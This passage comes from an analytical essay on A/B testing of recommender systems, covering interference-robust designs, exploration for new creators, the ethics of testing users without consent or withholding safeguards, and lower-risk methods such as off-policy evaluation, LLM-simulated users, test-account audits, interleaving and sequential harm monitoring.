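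The platform randomly divides items into a treated group, an untreated group of the same size, and a remainder. Half of the users see treated items first, then the remainder, then untreated items. The other half see untreated items first and treated items last. The platform leaves out items that aren't relevant enough and orders each group by relevance. It then compares how treated and untreated items perform when shown first, and scales up the difference to estimate what would happen if it treated every item.

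This works only if users focus mostly on the top of the list and each search has many relevant results. It also assumes that the effect on the top group is proportional to the effect on the whole list, and that users don't affect each other.

Habibi and colleagues tested the design in simulations based on hotel searches at Expedia, a travel site. They simulated a price rise that lowered the booking rate by 0.050. Over 500 runs, their design estimated the drop at 0.047 on average. Comparing hotels with and without the price rise gave 0.091, because people who avoided the more expensive hotels booked the cheaper ones instead. The design's standard error was 0.016, so a single test could be off by half the true effect. The researchers did not test the design on a live platform.

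The design is fairer to users than to sellers. The simulations put a quarter of hotels in the treated group and a quarter in the untreated group. For every user, the other half ranked below one of those groups, so in a live test those hotels would probably lose bookings even though the platform had changed nothing about them.

### Giving new work a chance

Some tests help creators. When a platform explores, as in the earlier example of the two songs, it recommends some items whose appeal is still uncertain. This gives new creators an audience they would otherwise lack, although viewers get slightly worse recommendations for now.

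Google reserved one position in a feed for recent videos with few positive responses. Once a video had enough responses, it left the reserved position and competed normally. Wang and colleagues tested this for a month with isolated groups of users and creators. Total viewing time fell by 0.12%, but viewing time for small creators rose by 5.5%. Creators in the treatment group also uploaded more, and the difference grew during the month. Since total viewing fell, the time small creators gained must have come from larger ones. In a separate experiment with a pool of roughly ten million recent videos, *Online Matching* (2023) reports that exploration reduced overall engagement by only 0.05%.

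An ordinary A/B test would mostly record the drawbacks of exploration, because the benefit comes later, when the recommender has more good videos to choose from, and by then users in both arms can see them. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) therefore followed isolated groups on one of the largest short-video platforms for three months. They counted positive responses only after a video had left the exploration stage. With exploration, 48% more videos passed 10,000 responses, 51% more passed a million and 54% more passed ten million. If exploration had mainly promoted mediocre videos, the increase should have been much smaller at the higher levels.

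Those figures may not hold exactly at full scale. Google's researchers argue that matching the shares of users and creators makes the result consistent with a full release, but the Snap experiment suggests that isolation itself reduces engagement with new posts. That loss would distort the comparison only if exploration made it larger or smaller, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

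Su and colleagues also tested whether users benefit from a larger choice of successful videos. For four weeks, they hid a random part of the catalogue from each user in the treatment arms. The number of satisfied daily visitors, with satisfaction estimated by a model trained on survey answers, fell roughly in proportion to the reduction in successful videos, and the fall grew over time. The researchers infer that adding successful videos would make more people satisfied. However, hiding videos also removes established favourites, which is probably worse than never having some new ones. Su and colleagues also note that the benefit could level off.

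Their more direct evidence comes from a six-week test of a ranking that gave videos whose appeal was uncertain a better chance of being shown. The number of satisfied daily users rose, and people responded positively to 1.25% more topics. The test didn't isolate creators, so it measured the effect on users without reducing the range of videos they could see.

Even when platforms explore, they judge creators on little evidence. Suppose a platform shows each new video to 100 people, and 5% of people would click on a particular one. That video has about a 12% chance of getting two clicks or fewer, in which case the platform may drop it and the creator may blame the video. Showing each video to 1,000 people would almost eliminate such mistakes, but the platform could then try out only a tenth as many videos without showing viewers untested videos more often.

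## When is it acceptable to test a possibly worse service on people who have not agreed?

Platforms rarely ask users or creators before putting them in a test. The main defence of this practice is that platforms also rarely ask before releasing a new version to everyone. If a company may give everyone ranking A or give everyone ranking B, then assigning people to A or B at random gives nobody a service that the company wasn't already free to give them. The test also shows which ranking is better, whereas a company that picks B on a hunch takes the same risk with all its users and learns less.

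In a 2015 newspaper article, Michelle Meyer, who studies research ethics, and the psychologist Christopher Chabris argued that people who condemn testing a change but accept releasing it untested are under a kind of moral illusion. Meyer, in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, calls this the "A/B illusion" and gives one of their examples. A chief executive suspects that employees would save more for retirement if a letter told them what colleagues of their age were saving. If she sends the letter to everyone and savings rise, she still won't know whether the letter was the cause. If she tells employees beforehand that she is comparing two letters, they may behave differently. She therefore has to either test without their consent or guess whether the letter works.

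A company's guess about which version of a service is better can be wrong. The education company Pearson added encouraging messages to its maths and computer science software at some schools but not others, and was criticised when the press found out. Meyer, Heck and colleagues point out in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019) that the students who got no encouragement attempted more problems. If Pearson had followed its instincts instead of running the test, it might have given everyone the worse version, probably without any complaints.

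Meyer defends testing without consent only when the risk is low, the test studies how a company's own practices affect people, and the participants come from the group that stands to benefit. Asking for consent would also have to spoil the result, not merely be inconvenient. Meyer supports independent review beforehand and telling participants afterwards, and thinks the Facebook emotion study should have had both.

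The best reply accepts the logic of the defence but questions its premise that a company is free to give everyone version B. If B is dangerous or dishonest, for instance, the company may not be free to do that, and then it can't justify giving B to half its users by pointing out that the other half got A. A critic can also accept that tests and untested releases deserve equal treatment, and conclude that releases should face more scrutiny. Meyer and colleagues agree that people can often reasonably demand a say before anyone imposes an untested policy on them.

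### Do people object to experiments or to what is in them?

Meyer and colleagues looked for the A/B illusion in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Each participant read about a single decision and rated how appropriate it was from 1 to 5. In the first study, a hospital director wanted to reduce infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Printing the precautions on doctors' badges scored 3.93 and displaying them on posters scored 4.35, but a randomised test of badges against posters scored 2.74. They found smaller effects in most of the other areas they tested, such as self-driving cars and retirement savings. For example, 19% of people objected to each of two retirement policies, while 37% objected to testing one against the other.

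Participants also explained their ratings, and the researchers categorised the explanations from four of the experiments. In those four, 18% of the people who rated a test complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% of those who rated a single policy made the same complaint, although the policy descriptions didn't mention consent either. Some participants assumed that experts already knew, or should know, which option was best, which may be why admitting uncertainty makes a decision look worse.

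Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), who study consumer decisions, thought that much of the effect came from the way Meyer and colleagues had compared the ratings. *Experimentation Aversion* explains the problem with two desserts. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, each dessert is unacceptable to 30% of people, but a dessert chosen at random is unacceptable to 60%, even though nobody dislikes randomisation. The fair comparison is therefore between each person's rating of the test and their rating of the policy they like less.

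Because each participant had rated only one option, Dietvorst and colleagues had to estimate the ratings of the less-liked policies by pairing the ratings of different people. In seven of the nine scenarios, the tests scored 3.48 on average and the less-liked policies 3.44, so the effect disappeared. It remained in the hospital scenario and in one about prescribing drugs. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that the descriptions of these two tests contained extra information. Only people who read about the hospital test learned that the director could have used both reminders and was withholding one.

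The same three researchers, Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, had also run six studies of corporate experiments. In *Critical condition*, they found that people accepted an experiment if they accepted every policy in it, even when it involved deception. Simonsohn applied this to the Facebook study in an Esade interview, *Why do people hate corporate experiments?* He said that users disliked what Facebook had done to their feeds, and would have disliked it even more if Facebook had done it to everyone without a test. He advises companies to ask users whether they would accept each version outside an experiment.

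Meyer's team then ran the comparison their critics had asked for. In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020), 1,955 people rated both policies and the test. In four of five scenarios, the test scored lower than the policy each person liked less. About 24% of participants objected to the test but to neither policy, which the dessert argument can't explain. However, when participants ranked the three options, 44% put the test last and 37% put it first.

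The size of the effect also seems to depend on the wording. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* describes seven later studies. Only one, an exact repetition of the original, found any aversion. The other six used different wording, and some of the seven recruited people outside the United States. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that those studies changed too many things at once to show which change mattered. For instance, participants judged several hospitals on six questions each instead of one doctor on one question, and may have stopped paying attention.

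People may also disapprove of an experiment and still choose to run it. In *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025) asked Germans about two ways of encouraging poor households to replace old refrigerators. Only 39% thought that testing the two ways against each other was the most moral option, but 61% of those asked what they would choose said they would run the test. In a separate group of 500 people, whose choices could decide what happened to 200 real households, 72% chose the test. These people could earn money later by predicting the results, and none of the risk fell on them. This is good evidence that people will run a test despite moral doubts in order to learn from it, but not that the households would have agreed.

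Some people seem to object to experiments themselves, though it is unclear how many. But Meyer and colleagues chose pairs of policies that people found acceptable, so their findings aren't evidence that people are mistaken when they object to a test in which one group gets a false score or goes without a safeguard.

### What would count as agreement?

Informed consent means that someone agrees freely, knowing what will happen, what the risks are and that they can refuse. Accepting a platform's terms of service is a poor substitute. Most people don't read the terms, which typically don't describe particular tests, and people usually can't refuse a test without giving up the service. Users also can't easily object to a change in ranking once it happens, because they are unlikely to notice it.

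A better argument is that people who know a service runs tests, and use it anyway, have implicitly agreed. CITP's *On the Ethics of A/B Testing*, a 2014 essay by the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, sets out two conditions for inferring this consent. Users must know about that type of test, and they must have a real choice about using the service. Someone whose employer requires them to use the service has shown only that they would rather be tested on than lose their job. Suppose 40% of users know about the tests and half of those could easily leave. The platform can then infer consent for only about 20% of a random sample, and it can't tell which users those are.

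Felten therefore proposes that the need for consent should grow with the risk. A company can test shades of blue without asking anyone. As the risk rises, implied consent is enough only if more users know about the tests and more of them are free to leave. Still riskier tests require explicit consent to the particular test, and people must be able to refuse without penalty. If the risk is extreme, or if people outside the test face significant risks, the test is wrong even if every participant agrees.

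This is more practical than asking for consent to every test or to none, but Felten doesn't say where to draw the lines or who should draw them. A platform often runs a test because it doesn't know the risk, and it has a commercial reason to call that risk low. Requiring explicit consent can also distort the result, since people who volunteer may differ from those who don't. That is a good reason to be cautious about generalising from volunteers, but it doesn't justify putting other people at serious risk without their consent.

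A company can sometimes ask for consent without revealing what it is testing. In medical trials, patients often agree to receive either a drug or a placebo without knowing which they will get. A platform could similarly ask people to join a test in which a new tool might not work for some of them. For a safety tool, it would also need to offer the working version to anyone who refused.

Users seem to want to be told when they are being studied. *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments* (Straub and colleagues, 2024) asked 499 American social media users how much nine features of a study affected their concern about it. Whether participants knew about the study ranked first, with 38% of respondents calling it extremely important, compared with 21% for the type of data and 11% for the length of data collection. But respondents on average found the four real experiments described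 to them somewhat acceptable. The questions were about academic research, so people might judge companies differently.

The survey counted both asking people beforehand and telling them afterwards as "awareness", so it doesn't show that most users would insist on explicit consent. In *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats*, Straub argues that users should help write the rules for such experiments, for example through citizen juries and advisory boards. A jury could decide which risks require individual consent, but its approval wouldn't mean that everyone in the test had consented.

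Consent is also only one consideration. The philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed four principles for medicine that apply just as well to online tests. Autonomy means respecting people's choices, justice means distributing benefits and risks fairly, non-maleficence means avoiding harm, and beneficence means doing good. A platform could respect autonomy by asking everyone's permission and still run an unfair test, for instance by recruiting only people who badly needed the money. The principles are not ranked for cases where they conflict, so they are more useful for finding problems than for settling them.

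### Real uncertainty, and where it runs out

Medical researchers face a similar conflict, because a doctor should give each patient the best available treatment but a trial assigns treatments at random. A common solution is to require equipoise, meaning real uncertainty among informed people about which arm of an experiment is better for participants. If nobody has good reason to prefer one treatment, researchers don't knowingly give any patient worse care.

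On a platform, equipoise requires uncertainty about which version is better for users. If a company doesn't know whether a change will raise advertising revenue but is fairly sure it will annoy people, there is no equipoise. A team that believes its new ranking is better may still be in equipoise, because teams are often wrong about such things. A requirement that ruled out every test in which someone expected one version to win would rule out most A/B tests. Equipoise also matters little when the difference is trivial, since most users wouldn't care which shade of blue they got.

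The defence works best when neither ranking has been tested. LinkedIn's tests of contact suggestions fit this case fairly well, because the company couldn't have known which version would help people find jobs. According to *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*, in medicine, too, people may regard a test of minor changes to usual care as quality improvement rather than research.

But equipoise can end during a test. If interim results show that one ranking clearly leads to more bullying, the company can no longer claim to be uncertain. The risk also depends on how different the rankings are. Changing the weight on comments from 5 to 6 will probably make the feed only slightly better or worse. Switching the target from likes to how many years people stay on the platform could change the feed in ways that nobody predicted, so the company needs more evidence of safety before it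 starts.

**A deliberately degraded service.** A company that makes search results less relevant or plays more advertisements expects most users to dislike the change, so there is no equipoise. The original defence may still work. Pandora was free to play every listener six ad breaks an hour, so it didn't obviously wrong anyone by doing this to a small group. The results can also help users, as when Google's experiments led it to show fewer ads on its mobile search pages.

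That argument covers things a company may reasonably set at a low level, such as the convenience of a free service, but not qualities that people depend on for their safety. A map service can test a less attractive design on people who haven't agreed, but it can't send some drivers along a road it knows to be dangerous to see how they react. The Facebook emotion study falls between these cases. Facebook was free to choose which posts to show, and it didn't know whether fewer happy posts would make people feel better or worse. But it was studying a possible effect on moods, so even a small average risk called for more than acceptance of the terms of service.

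Equipoise doesn't justify telling users something false. OkCupid may not have known whether people would enjoy talking to a match with a false score of 90%, but it knew the score was false. This was wrong because it took away information that people were using to make their own decision. *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media*, a comment on social media experiments, treats deception and missing consent as separate problems. For example, a platform could tell everyone that it runs tests and still mislead them about what a particular button does.

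Deception is sometimes the only way to separate the effect of a feature from the effect of believing in it. That may be a sufficient excuse if the stakes are low and the company corrects the false statement quickly. OkCupid told people their correct scores afterwards. If New York's allegation about TikTok's placebo safety tool is true, TikTok does not have this excuse, because the people who got the tool were asking for protection.

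When a company judges a protection good enough to release and gives it to 90% of its users, it presumably thinks the protection helps. Withholding it from the other 10% therefore seems to fail both tests, because informed people would prefer to have it and the company wouldn't want everyone to go without it.

The best reply is that a safeguard can be good enough to release without being proven to work. A filter meant to break up clusters of sad videos might also hide videos in which people describe how they recovered. Until the company measures the effect with a holdout, it could be giving everyone a safeguard that does harm. People tend to assume that a safeguard works, which is another example of the A/B illusion.

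Whether the reply succeeds depends on how uncertain the company really is and how many people it leaves without the safeguard. Suppose a platform has 100 million users and its feed causes some kind of distress a million times a year. The safeguard will either prevent 100,000 of these cases a year or add 20,000. The platform runs a one-year holdout and will withdraw the safeguard if it proves harmful.

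| Chance that the safeguard works | Users in the holdout | Expected extra cases from withholding it | Expected cases avoided in each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 880 | 2,000 |
| 90% | 10% | 8,800 | 2,000 |
| 99% | 1% | 988 | 200 |

In the first row, the safeguard would prevent an average of 0.9 × 100,000 − 0.1 × 20,000 = 88,000 cases a year if everyone had it, so withholding it from 1% of users causes an expected 880 extra cases. In return, the platform has a 10% chance of discovering a mistake that would otherwise cause 20,000 cases a year. The holdout makes up for its expected harm about five months after it ends. A 10% holdout takes more than four years to do so, and the extra users are unnecessary because 1% is enough to tell whether the safeguard prevents cases or causes them. If the platform is already 99% sure that the safeguard works, even the 1% holdout takes about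 five years to make up for its expected harm.

So a small holdout can be in users' interests even if most experts think the safeguard works. Someone who expected to use the service for years might agree to the first arrangement before knowing which group they would be in. But this holds only if the company measures the distress and acts on what it finds. If it mainly measures how much the safeguard reduces daily use, users get little in return for the risk, and the company might weaken the safeguard. TikTok's reported aim of balancing safety against daily active users therefore matters, as does the size of its holdout group.

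### Children, people in distress and creators

Even a test that is acceptable for most adults can be wrong for some of the people whom random selection puts in it.

Children can't give informed consent in the way adults can, and they may not recognise when a feed is affecting them. Parents can agree for them, but letting a child open an account is not the same as agreeing to a particular test. Banning all tests on children would be a mistake, because platforms would then release every change to them untested. Meyer makes a similar point about medicine, where women and people with AIDS demanded to be included in research because exclusion denied them its benefits. A reasonable rule would keep children out of tests that withhold a protection, mislead them or deliberately expose them to harm. A platform could still test improvements made for children, with parents' consent where there is a real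 risk.

A platform often doesn't know which of its users are in distress. If 1 user in 1,000 is in a crisis, a random group of a million contains about 1,000 of them. A slightly sadder feed could pose a tiny risk on average but a serious risk to them. Straub and colleagues support considering how a study can itself make people vulnerable, instead of relying only on fixed categories such as minors or prisoners. A test of video length and a test of videos about suicide might include the same people, but only the second is likely to endanger mainly those who are already suicidal.

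In tests that involve self-harm, eating disorders or similar subjects, it is safer to assume that every large group includes people at risk. If a platform tried to predict who is in distress and exclude them, it would miss some, and it would be guessing about people's mental health without asking them. Consent from the average participant doesn't solve this, since someone in a crisis may be less able to judge the risk.

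Creators who depend on a platform for their income are competent adults, and the harm they risk is mostly financial, but they often have no real choice about staying. Felten's condition that people must be free to leave therefore fails for many of them, however much they know about testing. The gig workers in the article that Straub's letter responds to, who look for jobs on platforms that experiment on them, are in much the same position.

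Creators may not be participants in a test on users, but by Felten's standard the users' agreement wouldn't be enough if the test put creators at significant risk. The usual 0.2% loss of audience is too small to count as significant, but the risk is significant when a trial moves publishers out of the main feed across a whole country. Unlike most harms to users, lost income is fairly easy to repay. If a test reduces the views of creators in the treatment arm by 20% on average, the platform can estimate what each of them would have earned and pay the difference. Payment won't restore lost followers or a damaged reputation, but it would give the platform a reason to keep its tests short.

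### Who should bear the risk?

Drawing participants at random from all users is fair if everyone later benefits from what the company learns. That is why Meyer requires participants to come from the group that stands to gain. But people who leave the service during the test get nothing from the improvement, and a better service can't make up for a serious harm.

The company may also gain far more than any participant. A reader of Felten's essay asked whether a company should pay 10,000 people if a harmless test on them raised its profits by $10 million a year, which is $1,000 per participant. If the test is harmless, these users don't seem to deserve the money more than everyone else whose use of the service generates profit. Payment makes more sense when participants take on a real risk or loss. Paying them would also require the company to tell them about the test, but a large payment could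 tempt people who need the money to accept risks they would otherwise refuse.

The question is most pressing when a test withholds a safeguard. Suppose a company believes a safeguard will protect users but fears it will reduce the time they spend in the app. The company can release it to everyone and accept that revenue might fall, or it can leave some users unprotected to measure how much revenue it would lose. The second choice shifts part of a commercial risk from the company to people who don't know they are carrying it. If the company already has good reason to think the safeguard prevents serious harm, it should release it to everyone without knowing the effect on revenue, because it can survive a fall in revenue more easily than a vulnerable user can survive a dangerous feed.

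## How can a recommender be tested with less exposure to harm?

A platform can learn a lot about a new version of its recommender before any user gets it, by analysing old records or running the new ranking on simulated users and test accounts. When it needs real people, it can limit how many it exposes and how much harm they could suffer, or ask for volunteers. These methods answer narrower questions than a full A/B test.

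### Reusing old records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new ranking rule would perform from records collected under an old one, so it exposes nobody. The simplest version, inverse propensity scoring, counts each recorded result more heavily if the new rule would show that item more often than the old one did:

$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid x_i)} \, r_i$$

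Here $x_i$ is what the platform knew about the user in record $i$, $a_i$ is the item it showed and $r_i$ is the result, such as 1 for a click and 0 for none. Each $\pi$ is the probability that a rule shows that item to that user.

Suppose the old rule shows item A 80% of the time and item B 20% of the time, and 1,000 recorded views include 80 clicks on A and 40 on B. The old rule gets 0.12 clicks per view. To estimate the result of a new rule that reverses the shares, each click on A counts 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 times and each click on B counts 0.8/0.2 = 4 times. The estimate is (80 × 0.25 + 40 × 4)/1,000 = 0.18 clicks per view. It is higher because the new rule shows B more often, and people clicked on B in 20% of its views, compared with 10% for A.

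The estimate is noisy because 40 real clicks account for 160 of the 180 weighted clicks. Its standard error is about 0.025, compared with 0.012 if the platform had used the new rule for 1,000 live views. If the old rule had shown B only 1% of the time, each click on B would count 80 times and the standard error would be about 0.11, which would make an estimate of 0.18 nearly useless.

If the old rule had never shown B, the formula would give 0.02, because it would count only the clicks on A. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, the estimate is too low by exactly the value of everything the new rule would show and the old rule never did. The records therefore need to come from a rule that chose partly at random. This is a serious restriction for feeds, because ten items can appear in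 more than 3.6 million orders, and many large platforms always show the order that scores highest.

Tanaka and colleagues try to avoid this problem by using the randomness in people's clicks. In their toy example, an item that the old rule always puts last gets a click 20% of the time, and the new rule would raise that to 48%, so they count each purchase that follows a click on this item as 2.4 purchases. This works if the platform can predict clicks well and if what people do after a click doesn't depend on the other items in the list. The method still can't evaluate an item that nobody saw.

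A platform can also add randomness to its recommendations. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) used records from a system that chose news articles uniformly at random. But *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which uniform choice produces wildly inaccurate estimates from small samples, and it recommends designing the rule that collects the records to suit the planned evaluation. Either way, the randomness affects real users. A platform shouldn't show people videos about self-harm at random to get better records, so the method is weakest for the content that most worries a safety team.

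Off-policy evaluation also can't estimate a result that isn't in the records. A platform that logged only clicks can estimate clicks, but not whether people slept badly or felt worse. Adding a monthly survey of well-being wouldn't help much, since each answer reflects hundreds of recommendations, whose weights are multiplied together. In the example above, a user who saw B ten times in a row would count as about a million users (4¹⁰). The records also can't show how creators would respond to the new rule.

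### Simulated users

Several companies have tried replacing the people in A/B tests with language models that simulate users. *AgentA/B* (2025) reported that simulated shoppers on Amazon.com behaved in line with the results of a test on humans, but described the tool as a complement to real testing, not a replacement. Larger comparisons followed in 2026.

In *SimGym*, Li, Malik and colleagues (2026) compared simulated shoppers with real A/B tests of new designs at 50 online shops hosted by Shopify. They built each shopper's profile from the shop's own traffic and had 600 of them browse both versions of each shop in a live browser, which took about five minutes per shop. The simulation correctly predicted whether more or fewer people would add something to their cart in 77% of cases. Its predictions correlated with the real changes at 0.55, explaining about 30% of the variation. The simulation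 got the direction right only 44% of the time without the profiles and 42% of the time without a memory of earlier pages.

In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, Benomar, Perelli and colleagues (2026) showed screenshots from 40 past marketing tests to simulated users. They cite an earlier system, SimAB, which generated its users from the screenshots instead of basing them on real behaviour.

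| Simulation | Real tests | Outcome | Direction correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimAB | 47 | Various | 67% |
| Li and colleagues | 50 | Adding to cart | 77% |
| Benomar and colleagues | 20 | Clicks | 75% |
| Benomar and colleagues | 20 | Subscriptions | 80% |

The method is probably less accurate than these figures suggest. Benomar and colleagues left out tests whose real result was unclear, and they found that the simulation was least reliable when the true effect was near zero, as it is for most ranking changes. They also tried four ways of asking the question and reported the best. The other three predicted the direction of the click tests correctly 40% to 45% of the time, which is worse than chance.

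A simulation that is 77% accurate could still spare many users a worse version. Suppose a team has 100 ideas, of which 20 would improve the service and 80 would make it worse. If the simulation is equally accurate for both kinds, it approves about 15 of the good ideas and 18 of the bad ones. The team then runs about 33 live tests instead of 100. About 18 of them expose users to a worse version, down from 80, but the simulation also rejects about five good ideas.

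The evidence for recommenders is thinner than for page designs. *AlignUSER* (2026) and *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) both used 55 past tests from a food recommendation platform. Each reported that its simulated users predicted the test results, measured by the number of pages people visited, better than earlier simulators did. Bougie and colleagues also used their simulation to choose settings for a live recommender. People viewed 59% of the items shown under those settings, compared with 52% under the old settings and 54% under settings chosen by a standard offline accuracy score.

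Simulated satisfaction is much less trustworthy. In *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) took simulated film viewers who were meant to browse little and told them to be highly active, without changing their tastes. In one simulator, their average satisfaction with the same recommender rose from 3.2 to 7.4. Even when nine in ten recommendations were poor matches, active viewers reported a satisfaction of 6.5, about twice the score that inactive viewers gave a much better list. On the real film site, more active users gave lower ratings. A platform could therefore make its recommender look better in this simulation just by making the simulated users more active.

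Simulated users can also bias the comparison between the arms of an experiment. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated 30-year-old man who talks to one of two AI health coaches. The language model may fill in the missing details about him by simulating a serious athlete if the coach uses technical language, or someone less fit if the coach speaks generally. The two arms then contain different people, so the comparison loses the main benefit of random assignment.

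Lin and colleagues suggest asking simulated users about something the test couldn't have changed, such as their race. If the answers differ between arms of the test, the simulated users have drifted. Lin and colleagues found this drift in several families of language models. Specifying more of the users' relevant traits in advance reduced it, but adding less relevant traits sometimes made it worse.

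The real tests in these comparisons measured clicks, purchases, subscriptions or browsing. There is no similar evidence that a simulated teenager becomes distressed when a real one would. Simulations can therefore help a platform discard bad ideas, but they can't establish that a feed is safe.

### Test accounts and counterfactual audits

A platform can use test accounts, rather than real users' accounts, to find out what a recommender shows people. For Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, the research firm Pattrn Analytics & Intelligence reviewed ways to evaluate recommenders in *Evaluating recommender systems in relation to the dissemination of illegal and harmful content* (2023). The report divides them into observation, experiments and self-reports. Observation includes measuring the share of all views that go to rule-breaking content, and self-reports include diaries and short surveys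 about what people have recently seen. Only experiments can show directly that a design choice caused a change, though surveying people before and after a major change gives some indication.

Test accounts, often called sock puppets, let a platform run an experiment without real participants. Suppose a platform creates 200 accounts with a registered age of 15. A script makes every account watch sad videos to the end and skip everything else. Half of the accounts get the current ranking and half get the new one. If sad videos make up 40% of the feed after 500 videos under the current ranking and 15% under the new one, the platform has learned that the new ranking recommends fewer sad videos to accounts that behave this way, without showing either feed to a child.

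But the accounts only behave as scripted. Real teenagers may watch fewer sad videos, search for them or put the phone down, and test accounts can't show whether viewers feel worse afterwards. The report for Ofcom also warns that real users may interact with the fake accounts and be misled by them. Some services avoid this by running automated accounts on a simulated copy of the platform.

Counterfactual audits are more precise about what to vary. Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, point out that a narrow feed isn't proof of a bad algorithm, since someone who gets only dog videos may want only dog videos. They therefore ask how the recommendations would change if the data were different. One measure, reachability, is the highest probability of getting item $k$ that a user could achieve by changing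 a limited part of their own history:

$$\max_{w \in W} P(Y^{w} = k),$$

where $W$ is the set of allowed changes and $Y^{w}$ is the next recommendation after change $w$. A job seeker who changes industry and still can't get the new kind of job recommended has little control over the system. A second measure, stability, is how far one user's recommendations can move when a few other users' data change. Low stability means that a small group could manipulate what everyone else sees.

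A platform can reverse the first measure to test how easily a user can get away from a subject. It could copy the histories of accounts with many sad videos, add twenty skips or press the reset button on the copies, and count the sad videos among the next 100 recommendations. TikTok could have used this audit to check whether its Algo Refresh tool changed people's feeds, without giving anyone a version that did nothing. The audit wouldn't have measured the effect on viewing time. Outsiders can rarely run such an audit or measure stability, because the audit requires access to the running system and measuring stability means retraining the recommender on altered data.

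### Getting more from fewer live users

Even if the earlier checks go well, a platform often needs to know how real people respond. It can test the recommender on fewer people by removing noise from the comparison.

**Interleaving** mixes two rankings into a single list. In one common version, the system tosses a coin to decide which ranking goes first, then alternates between them, each time adding the highest item that isn't yet in the list. The ranking whose items get more clicks wins. This resembles the method LinkedIn used to test rankings on creators, but the aim here is to find out which ranking users prefer.

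Interleaving is more sensitive than an ordinary A/B test because it compares the rankings within the same person. Suppose daily clicks have a variance of 81 between users and a further 9 from day to day. To detect a gain of one click a day, an A/B test needs 16 × 90 = 1,440 people per arm, or 2,880 in total. Interleaving removes the variance between users. Each ranking fills only half the list, so the gap between them shrinks to half a click, but the test still needs only about 8 × 9/0.5² = 288 people. Netflix reported in 2017 that interleaving needed less than a hundredth as many users as its most sensitive A/B measure.

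Interleaving can't show whether one ranking makes people sleep less, feel worse or leave the service, because everyone gets both rankings. It is useful for choosing the best of several candidates by clicks, so that only one goes on to a longer test.

Another approach uses the overlap between two versions. Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, observes that when both rankings would have shown the same item, the user's response adds noise to the comparison but no information. He gives each result the weight

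$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x) - \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)}{p\,\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x) + (1-p)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)},$$

where $p$ is the share of traffic in the treatment arm. If both rules were certain to show the item, the weight is zero. Jeunen proves that this estimate is never noisier than the usual difference between arms. If two fixed rankings agree in 90% of views and responses are equally noisy throughout, the variance falls by 90% and the test needs a tenth as many views.

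The gain is larger when the versions are more similar. In simulations with ten possible items, *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) found that variance fell a lot for similar versions and only slightly for very different ones. The gain also nearly disappears for outcomes measured over a long period. If someone sees 100 items a week and the versions have a 90% chance of agreeing on each, the chance that they agree on all 100 is about 1 in 38,000, so almost every answer to a weekly survey still counts in full.

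*Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (2026) designs a third rule for choosing what people see during the test, so that comparing two recommenders takes fewer people. Such a rule will tend to show more often the items that the two recommenders treat differently, which is a drawback if those are the items suspected of doing harm.

### Limiting the damage while a test runs

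Platforms already release new versions in steps, but they often choose the size of each step by habit. A simple rule can help them choose it for harms that should never happen, such as a feed showing a child a banned video. If none of $n$ people suffers the harm, the true rate is probably below $3/n$ (with 95% confidence). After 10,000 people without a case, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. Expanding to 100,000 people then risks up to about 30 cases, and expanding to 10 million risks up to about 3,000.

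Most harms also happen to people on the old version, so the platform has to compare the groups while the test is running. But repeatedly checking an ordinary significance test raises the chance of a false alarm. If a team checks ten times and stops as soon as a result passes the usual 5% threshold, that chance is about 19%.

A sequential test lets a team check for harm after every case while limiting the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the treatment and control arms are the same size and the team wants to detect a version that raises a harm by 50%. If the version is harmless, each new case is equally likely to come from either arm. If it raises the harm by 50%, each new case has a 60% chance of coming from the treatment arm. The team starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for each case in the treatment arm and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for each case in the control arm. For a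 harmless version, this is a fair game, because the average of 1.2 and 0.8 is 1. Someone who enters a fair game with £1 and plays without borrowing has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. So a team that stops the test when the score reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however often it checks.

| Stop at a score of | Highest chance of a false alarm | Average cases before stopping, if harm rises by 50% | Extra people harmed |
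|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | about 150 | about 30 |
| 5 | 20% | about 80 | about 16 |

The rule in the second row is usually better for deciding when to stop a test because of harm. A false alarm only delays a release, whereas waiting for stronger evidence means more people are hurt. A platform therefore need not be as certain to stop a test as it is to declare a success.

Rarer harms take longer to detect, even though the number of cases needed stays the same. If a harm affects 1 in 10,000 people a month, each arm has 410,000 people, and the new version raises the harm by 50%, the two arms together produce about 100 cases a month. The stricter rule then takes around six weeks and the looser one less than four. This test would usually miss a rise of 10%, which requires the far larger samples calculated earlier. It can also go wrong if the platform learns about cases late or if one incident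 produces many cases at once.

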